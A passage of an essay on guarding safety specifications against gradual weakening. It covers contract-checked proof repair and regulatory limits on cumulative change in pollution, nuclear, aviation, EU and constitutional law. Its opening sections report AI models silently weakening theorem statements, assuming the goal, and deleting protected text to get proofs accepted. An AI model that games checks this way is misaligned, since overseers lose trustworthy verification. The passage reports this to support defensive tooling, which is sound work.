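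*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a similar weakening in a larger project. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of a proof that one stage of a compiler preserves the behaviour of programs. The model got stuck on programs that never finish, where the proof relied on a bound on the number of steps. It silently removed the bound from the statement and filled the gap with a zero. Paraskevopoulou discovered this only when work on the top-level theorem required the bound.

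The model had some excuse, because the original statement was false under the definitions in use, as the model later showed with a counterexample. Better models will get stuck on fewer proofs, but no model can honestly prove a false statement, so it has to either report the problem or change the statement.

### Accepting a repair only within a written contract

The same four researchers built a tool to prevent unauthorised changes of this kind. In *CAPRI* (2026), Woodcock, Leite and colleagues accept a repair only if Isabelle accepts the new files and a separate program confirms that the edit stays within a written contract. The contract lists the text that may change, usually the body of one proof, and everything else must stay the same, byte for byte.

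The tool therefore rejects even a harmless spacing change outside the permitted region. Woodcock and colleagues chose this rule because an exact boundary is easier to check than a judgement about whether a change is minor. The rule also prevents the small change tolerance that Volokh describes, because nobody has to decide whether an edit is worth opposing.

They tested five ways of using the tool on twelve broken proofs, in 180 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 runs, but six of those results (4.2%) had changed protected text. In one, the model had added as an assumption the statement it was supposed to prove. In the other five, it had deleted text next to the proof. All six came from set-ups in which the model could edit the whole file and had up to four attempts.

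When the model could return only the body of the proof, it repaired 29 of 36 proofs and broke no contracts. In the comparable set-up with access to the whole file, it repaired 31 and broke three contracts. Losing two repairs seems a minor drawback, although these rates come from one model working on files that the researchers maintain themselves.

Other tools protect the statement in different ways:

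- *LLM2Cert* (2026) computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the theorem and rejects a proof if the fingerprint has changed.
- *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) extracts the specification from a finished program and compares it with the original clause by clause.
- Lean's *Comparator*, made for the proof assistant Lean, checks the theorem together with every definition that its statement uses.

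The check on definitions matters because someone can weaken a theorem by redefining "safe" without changing the theorem's wording. But a tool can't compare a definition that the original left blank. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks a solver to fill in true or false and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. The solver can instead enter the Riemann hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation recommends an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver fills in a blank. The placeholder terms in the tank project needed the same check.

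### Rebuilding from the first version

The team used CAPRI to rebuild the tank project in ten steps, starting again from the original nine files but reusing mathematics from the larger version. The files accepted at each step became the protected baseline for the next.

The baseline moves with each new contract, so the contract rule alone wouldn't stop gradual weakening. A developer could write ten contracts in a row, each authorising a slightly weaker theorem, and every edit would conform. The protection came from keeping the original obligations on record: if the team couldn't prove a theorem as stated, they needed a new contract that named the proposed change and kept the old obligation on record. The last step, for example, needed a wider contract that opened four files to editing and protected the rest.

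Isabelle and the contract checker accepted the final version on 31 July 2026, with all ten steps complete. Its overall guarantee no longer assumes any of the four requirements by name, but it does assume that a run fits a detailed mathematical description with clauses on strict safety and close tracking. The team has not yet proved that every run of the pump, sensors and controller fits that description.

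The team wrote out the missing theorem, gave it a reference number (DT-R011) and left it visibly unproved. A sceptic could object that this replaces one assumption with another, but it is more honest than the sixteen-file version. It is still not known whether the controller meets all four requirements.

This is also a single case study of a small system. The same team ran the project, classified its changes and repaired it, and nobody independent has checked the classification. A co-author replayed the final build and its checks and re-examined the 16 changes, which makes a clerical mistake less likely but doesn't test the team's shared judgement. The team didn't compare the repair with other methods or formally verify the contract checker. The case shows that drift can happen in machine-checked work, but doesn't indicate how often it does.

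### Testing a new rule against the original

A contract can freeze a rule's text, but sometimes the rule has to change, and someone must then work out what the new version permits. The standard method for formal rules is a refinement test, in which a program searches for a behaviour that satisfies the new rule but breaks the original. The program reports any such behaviour it finds as a counterexample. If none exists, the new rule is a refinement of the original.

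Suppose a tank is 10 decimetres deep, a gauge reads whole decimetres from 0 to 10, and the rule covers three readings in a row. Under the original rule, no reading may exceed 7. One proposed amendment raises the cap to 8. Another keeps the cap of 7 but applies it to the average of the three readings.

| | Cap of 8 on each reading | Cap of 7 on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement of the original? | No | No |
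| Counterexample | 7, 7, 8 | 1, 10, 10 |
| Newly permitted series of readings | 217 | 654 |
| Furthest above the old cap | 1 decimetre | 3 decimetres |

The original permits 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 series, the cap of 8 permits 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, and the cap on the average permits 1,166. The counterexample immediately shows that the second amendment allows a full tank, though the amendment may look milder because the number stays the same.

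Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a test like this for policies that control who can use a company's data and computers. According to *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026), AWS's Zelkova tool translates policies into logical formulas and compares their permissiveness at large scale. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains that the online editor compares an edited policy with the existing version, which is a stepwise check. But AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes comparing a policy with a reference policy, and gives the existing version as only one example of a reference. An administrator who keeps the first policy on file could use it as the reference every time.

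### Measuring what the new rule adds

After a refinement test fails, a reviewer still needs to know how much the amendment relaxes the rule. The most direct approach is counting. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) counts the requests that one policy allows and the other refuses. For rules about behaviour over time, the count needs a limit on length because, as *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) points out, any such rule that permits anything permits infinitely many behaviours. The chosen length also affects the answer. In the tank example, the cap of 8 permits about 1.4 times as many series as the original over three readings, and about 130,000 times as many over 100.

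In *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018) measure how fast the number of permitted behaviours grows with length, so they don't have to choose a particular length. They can also rank rules that a refinement test can't put in order. With three switches, "A and B must always be on" permits two of the eight possible settings, while "C must always be on" permits four. The first rule is stricter by this measure, yet it allows A and B to be on with C off, which the second forbids. If C opens an emergency valve, replacing the second rule with the first would be dangerous even though it reduces the number of permitted settings.

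The growth rate can also miss a relaxation. An amendment that let the tank exceed its cap once, at any time, would leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. Cavezza and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't always distinguish a weaker rule from a stricter one, and they guarantee this distinction only for a particular class of rules.

Probability gives more weight to likely behaviours. Suppose that, once the rule allows it, one reading in 1,000 reaches 8 decimetres. If readings are independent and taken every minute, the chance of at least one such reading in a day is about 76%. The rate of one in 1,000 has to be a forecast, because the old rule kept the water below that level and so there are no records of how often it would get there.

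A safety margin measures how far the new behaviour can go beyond the old, as in the last row of the tank table. The one-way version of this distance in *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* is zero exactly when the new rule permits nothing that the old one didn't. Raising a limit from 0.40 to 0.44 gives a distance of 0.04. The method assumes that limits are "at or below" a value, so it couldn't detect the change from "<" to "≤". It also gives the same result however long the water can stay above the old limit.

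### Where the comparison breaks down

No algorithm can settle every comparison between two statements in the logic that Isabelle uses, so sometimes a person has to find the proof. Statements in simpler notations can also be hard to compare. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (2026) reports that no industrial-strength checkers exist for one notation for rules with deadlines. Its researchers translated the rules into a simpler notation and looked for counterexamples up to a fixed length. A search of that kind that covers 50 steps would miss a violation that first occurs at step 51.

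Changing a rule's vocabulary causes a different problem. If an amendment replaces the cap on the water level with a cap on the pump's flow, comparing the two rules requires a model of how flow affects level. If that model ignores rain falling into an open tank, the amendment can pass the test and still let the tank overflow. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* measures distance over a chosen collection of possible behaviours, so anything missing from the collection cannot affect the result.

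The tank researchers handled changed vocabulary by mapping old declarations to new ones and marking each as preserved, renamed, split, merged and so on. The work was slow and relied on their judgement, and a large specification would need far more of this work.

The original specification may also be too weak to serve as a good baseline. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote formal specifications for real software repairs, and only 56% passed an audit. Most of the failed specifications left part of the required behaviour unrestricted.

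Ma and colleagues tested the specifications in their benchmark by introducing small errors into correct programs and checking that the specifications rejected them. A safety board could keep a similar collection of bad designs and check that every new version of its rules rejects them. For example, a controller that fills the tank exactly to the brim would have failed the first tank specification but passed the drifted one. Such a collection can't prove that a rule is as strict as before, but it may be useful when an exact comparison is impossible.

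### A tolerance budget with a proof

The rebuilt tank project includes a proof that limits accumulated error. An ideal design, a simplified computer model and real water never match perfectly, but the total error is at most the sum of the tolerances between these layers, again by the triangle inequality. If the computer model stays within 2 cm of the ideal and the real water stays within 3 cm of the computer model, the real water is within 5 cm of the ideal. Two further theorems show that safety and tracking carry over from the ideal system to an approximate one, so a design that keeps the ideal water level more than 5 cm below the rim is also safe in practice.

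The theorem covers layers of one design, not a series of amendments. But the same arithmetic could support a cumulative limit if a board required each amendment to include a proof that the sum so far stays within the total.

### When the system leaves its safety case

A proof about a design gives little information about how people operate the system years later. Denney and Pai use operating data to detect this kind of practical drift. In their example of a self-taxiing aircraft, one safeguard is switching off an unreliable vision system in time. They estimate how often each safeguard works, update the estimate as data arrive, and use it to calculate the risk of the aircraft leaving the side of the runway. Safeguards fail much more often than aircraft leave runways, so a change in how well they work can show up before any accident.

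In an example with invented figures, the vision safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests (75%) before approval. Operators then let the vision system stay on for longer, and the safeguard failed in four of ten taxi operations. Combining these results lowers its estimated success rate to 30 out of 42, or 71%. The runway markings also appear to be hard to see more often than the safety case assumed. With both updates, the estimated risk rises from about 16 to 24 per million operations, or 1.49 times the approved baseline.

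The risk still counts as low on aviation's coarse scale, which suggests the change may be acceptable. The operators then let the aircraft stray further from the centreline before it brakes. The risk rises to about 240 per million, which is 15 times the baseline and above the approved target, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

Denney and Pai insist on judging failures by the safeguard's original requirement, even after operators have relaxed it. Under the relaxed requirement, some of the four failures might count as successes, and the estimate might not fall.

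Ten operations provide only weak evidence, because the drop from 75% to 71% is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate (about 7 percentage points) and could be due to chance. Denney and Pai therefore recommend tracking the ratio to the approved baseline over time, because a steady rise is better evidence of drift than one high figure.

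## Regulations that limit total change

Denney and Pai's ratio to an approved baseline is still a research proposal, but some regulators have dealt with accumulated change for decades. American air pollution law sets a numerical threshold for total change. American nuclear and aviation regulators rely more on judgement, and EU environmental law targets applicants who split a large project into small ones.

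| Scheme | Baseline | Unit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution (US) | The area's air when the first major plant applied | Micrograms per cubic metre | The state refuses the permit unless other pollution falls |
| Nuclear changes without approval (US) | The plant's safety report, including recent changes | Accident frequency, equipment failures, radiation dose and others | The operator must apply for a licence amendment |
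| Nuclear changes with approval (US) | The plant as it now runs | Core damage per reactor-year | The regulator looks harder, and normally won't consider large increases |
| Aircraft (US) | An approved design, plus relevant earlier changes | None; experts judge | The manufacturer must meet current standards, or get a new certificate |
| Environmental assessment (EU) | The whole project | Hectares, kilometres and so on | The developer must assess the effects |

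### Air pollution: a fixed allowance

National air quality standards in the United States limit how polluted the air in any area may be. On their own, they would let a place with very clean air get steadily dirtier until it reached the limit. In 1977 Congress added the Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* (2020), the programme applies where the air is better than the standards require. Each area gets an *increment*, which the agency defines as the maximum increase in pollution allowed above the baseline.

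The increments depend on the class of area. Class I covers large national parks and wilderness areas, and nearly everywhere else is Class II. A state can move an area to Class III to allow more industry, though states have apparently never done so. The current figures, which also appear in state rules such as the Illinois General Assembly's *Ambient Air Increments* and a table from the Nevada Division of Environmental Protection, are in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³):

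| Pollutant | Averaged over | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | Year | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| | 24 hours | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Coarser particles (PM10) | Year | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| | 24 hours | 8 | 30 | 60 |
| Sulphur dioxide | Year | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| | 24 hours | 5 | 91 | 182 |
| | 3 hours | 25 | 512 | 700 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Year | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |

An area's baseline date is the date when someone first files a complete application for a major plant there after a national trigger date, which for PM2.5 is 20 October 2011. If that application came in June 2014, the baseline is essentially the area's pollution level in that month. From then on, any increase in pollution uses up the increment, including increases from traffic and small boilers that need no permit under the programme. A major plant's PM2.5 emissions also count if its construction began after 20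 October 2010, even if the area's baseline date came years later.

Because the baseline is not set until the first application, earlier growth does not count against the increment. If small sources added 1 µg/m³ between 2011 and 2014, for example, that amount is now part of the baseline. A federal rule for Utah, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Significant deterioration of air quality*, prevents the state from getting a new baseline by redrawing an area's boundary. The redrawn area may not cut across the zone appreciably affected by the plant that set the baseline date. For PM2.5, that zone is anywhere the plant adds at least 0.3 µg/m³ to the annual average.

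Here is how four plants might use the 24-hour PM2.5 increment in a Class II area with a baseline of 20 µg/m³:

| Plant | Adds at the worst-affected spot | Total used | Left of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Second | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Third | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Fourth (requested) | 2.5 | 10.5 | Over by 1.5 |

The fourth plant is cleaner than the first and no dirtier than the second, but the state can't approve it as designed. Its owner can cut its contribution to 1.0 µg/m³, pay an existing factory to reduce pollution at that spot by 1.5, or build somewhere the plumes don't overlap. Total pollution must also stay within the national standard, which is 35 µg/m³ for 24-hour PM2.5, so an area that started at 28 could add only about 7, not 9 (ignoring differences in how the two limits average over days).

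EPA's 2010 rule that created the PM2.5 increments also set "significant impact levels", below which a plant could skip the full cumulative analysis. The 24-hour level for Class II areas was 1.2 µg/m³. After the third plant in the table, a plant adding 1.1 µg/m³ would have passed this screen and raised the total to 9.1. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and EPA conceded that the rule's text gave permitting authorities no discretion to deal with such cases. A federal appeals court struck down the provision in 2013. EPA still recommends screening levels, but as guidance that a state can depart from when little of the increment is left.

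Each place may exceed a 24-hour or 3-hour increment once a year. In Class I areas, the burden of proof depends on whether a plant would stay within the increment. If it would, the official in charge of the park can still block the permit by showing that the pollution would harm the park, for instance by spoiling the view. If it wouldn't, the owner has to convince the official that there would be no harm, and then gets a waiver with looser limits.

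It is hard to say how well this has worked. Sulphur dioxide levels in American air have fallen by more than 90% since 1980, but much of that fall is due to a separate acid rain programme and the decline of coal. The limit can also be hard to apply. In 2003 EPA's modelling suggested that sulphur dioxide had exceeded the Class I increments in parts of North Dakota and Montana. North Dakota's officials made different assumptions about past emissions and about plants with waivers, and found no violation. The two sides had to negotiate a modelling method. A fixed baseline is less useful without good records of conditions on the baseline date.

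### Nuclear plants: many minimal increases

An American nuclear plant makes too many small alterations for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve each one. Under a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59, the operator needs approval only if a change meets one of eight criteria. These include causing "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either, and making a new type of accident possible.

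The baseline moves by design, because the operator compares each change with the plant's updated safety analysis report, which the regulation treats as already including any changes made since the last update. Under NRC-endorsed guidance from the industry's trade body, a rise of up to 10% in an accident's frequency generally counts as minimal. Ten successive 10% rises would make the accident about 2.6 times as frequent.

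For radiation doses, the guidance counts an increase as minimal if it uses no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose an accident would give somebody 50 millisieverts and the limit is 250. The first change can add 20, a tenth of the gap of 200. The second can add only 18, because the gap has shrunk to 180. After ten such changes the dose is about 180, and no number of further changes can take it past 250. (Lower ceilings apply to some accidents.) A stepwise check can therefore limit the total if it caps each step at a share of the remaining margin rather than of the current value, although operators can still use most of the margin.

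Larger changes need NRC approval, and operators often support them with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. The main guide is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. This third revision is still the latest on a list of guides published by the NRC. The guide's thresholds for *core damage frequency*, the estimated rate of accidents that damage the reactor's fuel, are easier to read as accidents per million years of reactor operation:

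- An increase of less than 1 counts as very small, and the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total.
- The NRC will consider an increase between 1 and 10 only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 100.
- It would not normally consider an increase above 10.

A parallel set of limits, ten times stricter, covers accidents that quickly release a lot of radioactivity. A change has to satisfy both sets.

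Now suppose a plant starts at 50 and asks for a series of changes that each add 0.9:

| Changes so far | Core damage frequency | Total increase | How the NRC would treat the total as one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9 | 0.9 | Very small |
| 11 | 59.9 | 9.9 | Considered, since the plant is below 100 |
| 12 | 60.8 | 10.8 | Not normally considered |
| 56 | 100.4 | 50.4 | Not normally considered |

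Every change in the series counts as very small. The NRC anticipates this problem and asks that decisions "track and consider the cumulative effect of such changes", including any that reduce risk. When a plant gets close to a threshold, the operator should also report the effect of earlier changes and the trend. But the guide has no numerical limit on the accumulated increase, and the NRC describes its boundaries as indicative. The practical limit is the total of 100. Even at that level, a very small increase isn't ruled out, although NRC staff want the focus to shift to reducing risk if the total appears to be considerably higher.

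The limit of 100 on the total does more to restrict larger increases. A plant that starts at 50 and adds 5 each time can make nine changes and reach 95, but the tenth would bring it to 100 and fail the test. The estimated total can also fall without any change to the plant. If engineers improve the model and the estimate drops from 95 to 70, the operator has room for more increases. That may be reasonable if the old estimate was too high, but it gives operators a reason to refine the model wherever they expect that to lower the estimate.

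Regulatory Guide 1.174 does not apply to changes operators make on their own authority under 10 CFR 50.59, but the two may soon be more closely connected. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting operators use core damage estimates to show that an increase is minimal, if they also maintain safety margins and backup defences. If "minimal" came to mean less than 1 per million, an operator could make all 56 changes in that series without NRC approval. The proposal's accompanying explanation discusses how to judge a single change, so any limit on the total would depend largely on whether the final guidance makes operators add the increases up.

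The NRC has a decent argument for the proposal. Risk models have improved greatly since it declined to allow them for this purpose in 1999, and a good model can reveal weaknesses that traditional analysis misses. The agency already uses such models in fire protection and maintenance. Its *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (June 2026) also endorses a risk-based way to evaluate changes at plants that follow newer industry licensing guidance.

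A second part of the proposal may matter more for cumulative weakening. At present, an operator usually needs approval to replace a method of safety analysis, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. The proposal would let an operator with an NRC-approved programme for validating its models change methods without a separate review. In 1997 NRC staff warned that comparing a result from an old method with one from a new method was not a valid way to judge a change. The operator had to calculate the risk before and after with the same method, because otherwise an improvement in the calculation could hide a decline in the plant's safety.

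Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 29 December 2026 as the planned date of the final rule, but in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review it around the end of the year or early in 2027. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* on the first major reactor rule finished under the same presidential order, but that rule covered a different subject.

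The best-known failure under 10 CFR 50.59 involved one large change instead of many small ones. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant and treated most of the redesign as a change it could make without prior NRC approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of tubes. The plant never restarted. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing chances to question whether the new design needed a licence amendment. The case shows how much depends on how the operator classifies a change, but it isn't evidence about long series of changes, on which there seems to be little public data.

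### Aircraft: when old standards no longer apply

Aviation regulators face a different version of the problem because an aircraft design can stay in production for half a century while safety standards improve. Before the early 1940s, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a manufacturer that changed an aircraft's engine had to apply for a new type certificate (the approval of a design) and meet the standards in force at the time. Later rules often let manufacturers keep the old standards. The FAA tightened those rules in 2000 because small approved changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product", according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

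The rule, 14 CFR 21.101, starts from the presumption that a changed aircraft must meet current standards. The manufacturer can keep older ones in three situations:

- The change is not significant.
- The change doesn't affect that part of the aircraft.
- Meeting the current standard would be impractical or would add little to safety.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. A separate rule, 14 CFR 21.19, requires a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

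Under the FAA's advisory circular on the rule, reviewers should judge whether a change is significant in the context of all previous relevant design changes. This is a form of baseline check, but it has no numerical threshold or running total, so two engineers could agree on every change since an aircraft's first version and still disagree about whether the latest one made the total significant.

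Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much an aircraft can change under the rule without needing a new type certificate. The first 737, which the FAA certified in 1967, was about 29 metres long and had a maximum takeoff weight of about 50 tonnes. The MAX 8 is 39.5 metres long and has a maximum takeoff weight of about 82 tonnes. The FAA certified it in March 2017 by amending the original certificate. It had classified the change as significant, so the changed parts had to meet current standards, but not as substantial enough to require a new certificate. The FAA also granted exceptions, most notably from part of the current standard for systems that alert pilots to faults, because Boeing had argued that meeting the whole standard on the old design would be impractical.

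The MAX had larger engines, further forward on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. The first version worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, but it still relied on one sensor at a time. False readings repeatedly set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

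In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. As a result, FAA staff who knew about the early version of the software may not have understood what it had become. The panel also criticised the changed product rule for directing attention to the parts that had changed. It wanted regulators to evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft, and to have criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety features.

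A committee appointed by the US transport secretary thought in January 2020 that requiring a new type certificate would not necessarily have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. That seems right about MCAS, since reviewers can overlook a flaw in a new design too. The case for a new certificate is stronger for the alerting system, where the exception was made because the design was old.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time the aircraft's angle got too steep. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required the FAA to review the changed product rule, and it required a modern alerting system for new certificates issued more than two years later. Two further versions of the MAX missed that deadline, and in December 2022 Congress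 exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to them and to existing aircraft.

The rule itself has changed more slowly. The FAA still lists *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) as its current guidance, and an advisory committee finished its recommendations only in July 2026, in the *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). The committee wants the test for a new certificate to compare the finished aircraft with a defined *reference type design*, instead of assessing how extensive the latest change is. This would move the rule from a stepwise check to a baseline check. The committee also proposes a standard format for recording which standards an aircraft meets, and a process for public comment on exceptions for impracticality.

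Other recommendations would make the test less demanding. A large change in design, power, thrust or weight alone would not be enough to require a new certificate, and some aircraft could be exempt even if the change was extensive. The committee would also stop regulators from considering later revisions of the standards when they decide whether a change is significant. This would make decisions more predictable, but regulators could then classify the same modest change to a 1967 design and a 2017 design alike, however far the older design had fallen behind current standards.

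### Dividing a project to avoid assessment

EU law requires developers to assess the environmental effects of projects such as motorways and large quarries before authorities approve them. For many other kinds of project, member states can set size thresholds or decide case by case whether to require an assessment. A developer who knows the threshold can try to keep a project just below it.

Ireland's thresholds for requiring an assessment included 200 hectares for new forests and 50 for peat extraction. In September 1999, the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96) that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by considering only the size of projects and ignoring their nature, location and cumulative effects. A small plantation on a rare bog could therefore go unassessed. The Court added that a state must not let developers evade the law by splitting projects. Ireland didn't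 dispute that no peat extraction project had ever been assessed, although mechanised digging was steadily destroying its bogs.

Ireland had tried to prevent splitting by counting towards its forestry threshold any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. An owner could still plant 190 hectares, wait three years, and plant another 190 next door, and two neighbours could each plant 190 hectares without waiting.

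Later judgments applied the principle to other ways of dividing a project:

- **Length.** Spain had treated 13.2 km of a 251 km railway route as a local project. The Court ruled in 2004 (C-227/01) that a state can't exempt a long-distance line by approving it in short sections.
- **Borders.** A power line from Italy to Austria had only about 7.4 km on the Austrian side, below the 15 km threshold, and about 41 km in Italy. In 2009 (C-205/08) the Court told Austria to count the whole line.
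- **Time.** Austrian law required an assessment of airport alterations only if they would add at least 20,000 flights a year. In 2013 (C-244/12), in a case about Salzburg airport, the Court rejected that threshold and held that authorities may have to consider an earlier terminal together with the new buildings.

The Salzburg case is closest to a series of amendments, because the first step was already finished when the second came up for review. But the protection has gaps. In 2011 (C-275/09) the Court decided that renewing Brussels Airport's operating permit was not a "project" if it involved no physical works. An airport can therefore become noisier without triggering this protection, as long as it builds nothing. States can also exempt some defence projects and, in exceptional cases, other projects.

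Even a perfect rule against splitting projects wouldn't cap the damage, because it only requires an assessment, after which the authority may approve the whole project. The assessment is still useful because someone has to examine the total effect and publish the findings. But enforcement is slow. The developers of the Derrybrien wind farm in Ireland applied for permission in three phases between 1997 and 2000, and in October 2003 construction set off a huge peat slide. The Court ruled against Ireland in 2008 for failing to ensure a proper assessment. The failure involved more than splitting, but Ireland had still not corrected it by November 2019, when the Court fined it €5 million plus €15,000 for each further day of delay.

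### Choices for an amendable safety specification

A board could borrow from all four schemes to protect the warehouse robot's speed cap from a long series of amendments. The first decision is the baseline, which should take effect when the board adopts the specification. If it took effect only at the first request, as it does under air pollution law, any loosening before then would become part of the baseline. The board should keep the test data behind the original cap as well as its text. Otherwise it may end up arguing years later about what the baseline was, as EPA and North Dakota did.

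A fixed baseline doesn't have to be permanent, but an ordinary amendment should not reset it. Under the nuclear rule on self-approved changes, the baseline does reset, so small changes can accumulate without limit except where the rule's dose test measures each step against a hard limit. A board could follow air pollution law, which combines an allowance above the baseline with an absolute ceiling. With a cumulative limit of 20% and a ceiling of 1.5 m/s, a later board that moved the baseline to 1.4 m/s could add only 0.1 m/s, instead of the 0.28 m/s that the 20% limit alone would allow.

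Next, the board should set a separate limit for each hazard. For the robot, these might be collision energy and stopping distance. If the speed cap rose to 1.17 m/s, better brakes could keep the stopping distance at its original value, but a person who stepped out directly in front of the robot would be hit with about 205 joules instead of 150. Separate limits sometimes block a good change, such as one that makes impacts slightly harder but collisions far less frequent, so the board could allow exceptions if it records the reason.

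Air pollution law and the nuclear guide both allow reductions in pollution or risk to offset increases, under conditions worth copying. A pollution cut can offset only an increase in the same pollutant, and only where the air actually gets cleaner. The NRC says that operators should not offset an increase in risk from more likely events, such as a broken steam generator tube, with improvements for unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. Similarly, in the warehouse, a lower speed limit in an aisle that robots never use should not offset a higher one at the packing station.

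A limit on change within a time window is a poor substitute for a permanent limit on total change. If the board allowed a 20% increase every three years, measured each time from the current cap, the cap could reach about 2.5 m/s after five periods. A short window is useful as an additional limit because it slows change, giving rare accidents time to occur before the next relaxation. The permanent limit should still apply.

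The last choice is who keeps the record. Nuclear operators judge and document their own changes and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. This is inexpensive, and operators know their plants best, but they have an interest in calling a change minimal. A safety board could let applicants do the calculations while an independent registrar keeps the official total. The registrar would hold the original rule, the current one, every exception and the method of measurement. When an applicant proposed a new method, the registrar would use it to recalculate the figures for both the original and the current rule, so that nobody mistook an effect of the new method for a change in the robot.

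## Courts that judge constitutional amendments as a series

Changes to a constitution's rules on elections, courts and rights can't be added up in a single unit, unlike changes to a robot's speed, which a safety board can measure in metres per second. Some judges have still tried to decide when a constitution has changed too much. They start from the idea of an *unconstitutional constitutional amendment*. Even if legislators follow every step of the amendment procedure, an amendment is invalid if it destroys the core of the constitution that gave them the power to amend.

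In 1973, India's Supreme Court established the best-known version, the *basic structure doctrine*, in *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala*. It held by seven votes to six that Parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its basic structure. The Court has never listed everything the structure includes, but the elements it has recognised include secularism, federalism and judicial review. In 1976, Indira Gandhi's government passed an amendment declaring Parliament's amending power unlimited. The Court struck this down in 1980, reasoning that a body with a limited power can't use that power to remove its limits.

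Colombia's Constitutional Court uses a *substitution test*. The constitution lets the Court review amendments only for procedural errors. In 2003 the Court decided that acting without authority counts as such an error, and that Congress has the authority to reform the constitution but not to replace it. To apply the test, the judges identify an essential element of the constitution and show that several provisions depend on it. They then compare this element with what the amendment would put in its place, and strike down the amendment if the new element is opposite or completely different.

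### When quantity becomes quality

Both tests work best against a single drastic amendment. Roznai (2021), in *The Straw that Broke the Back of the Constitution*, argues that courts reviewing an amendment should also consider earlier ones, because amendments that are each acceptable alone may together replace the constitution.

Roznai, an Israeli legal scholar, uses two examples in which a change in quantity eventually becomes a change in kind. The first is a puzzle from the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make it one, yet enough grains do make a heap. The second example, borrowed from Hegel, is water that gets steadily colder until a further small drop in temperature turns it to ice.

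Constitutions are more like the heap than the freezing water, because nobody can measure the point at which the change happens, and Roznai concedes that the line is hard to draw. Courts can still judge these cases, since people can recognise a heap without knowing which grain made it, and courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable" every day. But a government that loses such a case can always reply that its amendment was hardly different from the last one the court accepted.

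Roznai's practical concern is elected governments that dismantle democracy gradually. In *Democratic Erosion, Populist Constitutionalism and the Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment Doctrine*, Roznai and Hostovsky Brandes (2019) point out that gradual change also makes it hard to identify the benchmark for judging an amendment. They want courts to weigh the combined effect of the series. Rosalind Dixon and David Landau propose a narrower test, which Roznai cites. Under it, a court could strike down only changes that it is confident will substantially harm the democratic order, "either alone or in conjunction with other changes".

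### Courts that have taken earlier amendments into account

Roznai's clearest example is Colombia, whose 1991 constitution allowed a president only one four-year term. After Álvaro Uribe won the presidency in 2002, his supporters passed an amendment allowing a second term, which the Constitutional Court upheld in 2005. His supporters then sought an amendment allowing a third term, which the Court blocked in 2010. Each amendment would have added four years, so the two are equally large under a stepwise check. A baseline check would compare the original four years with eight for the first amendment and twelve for the second.

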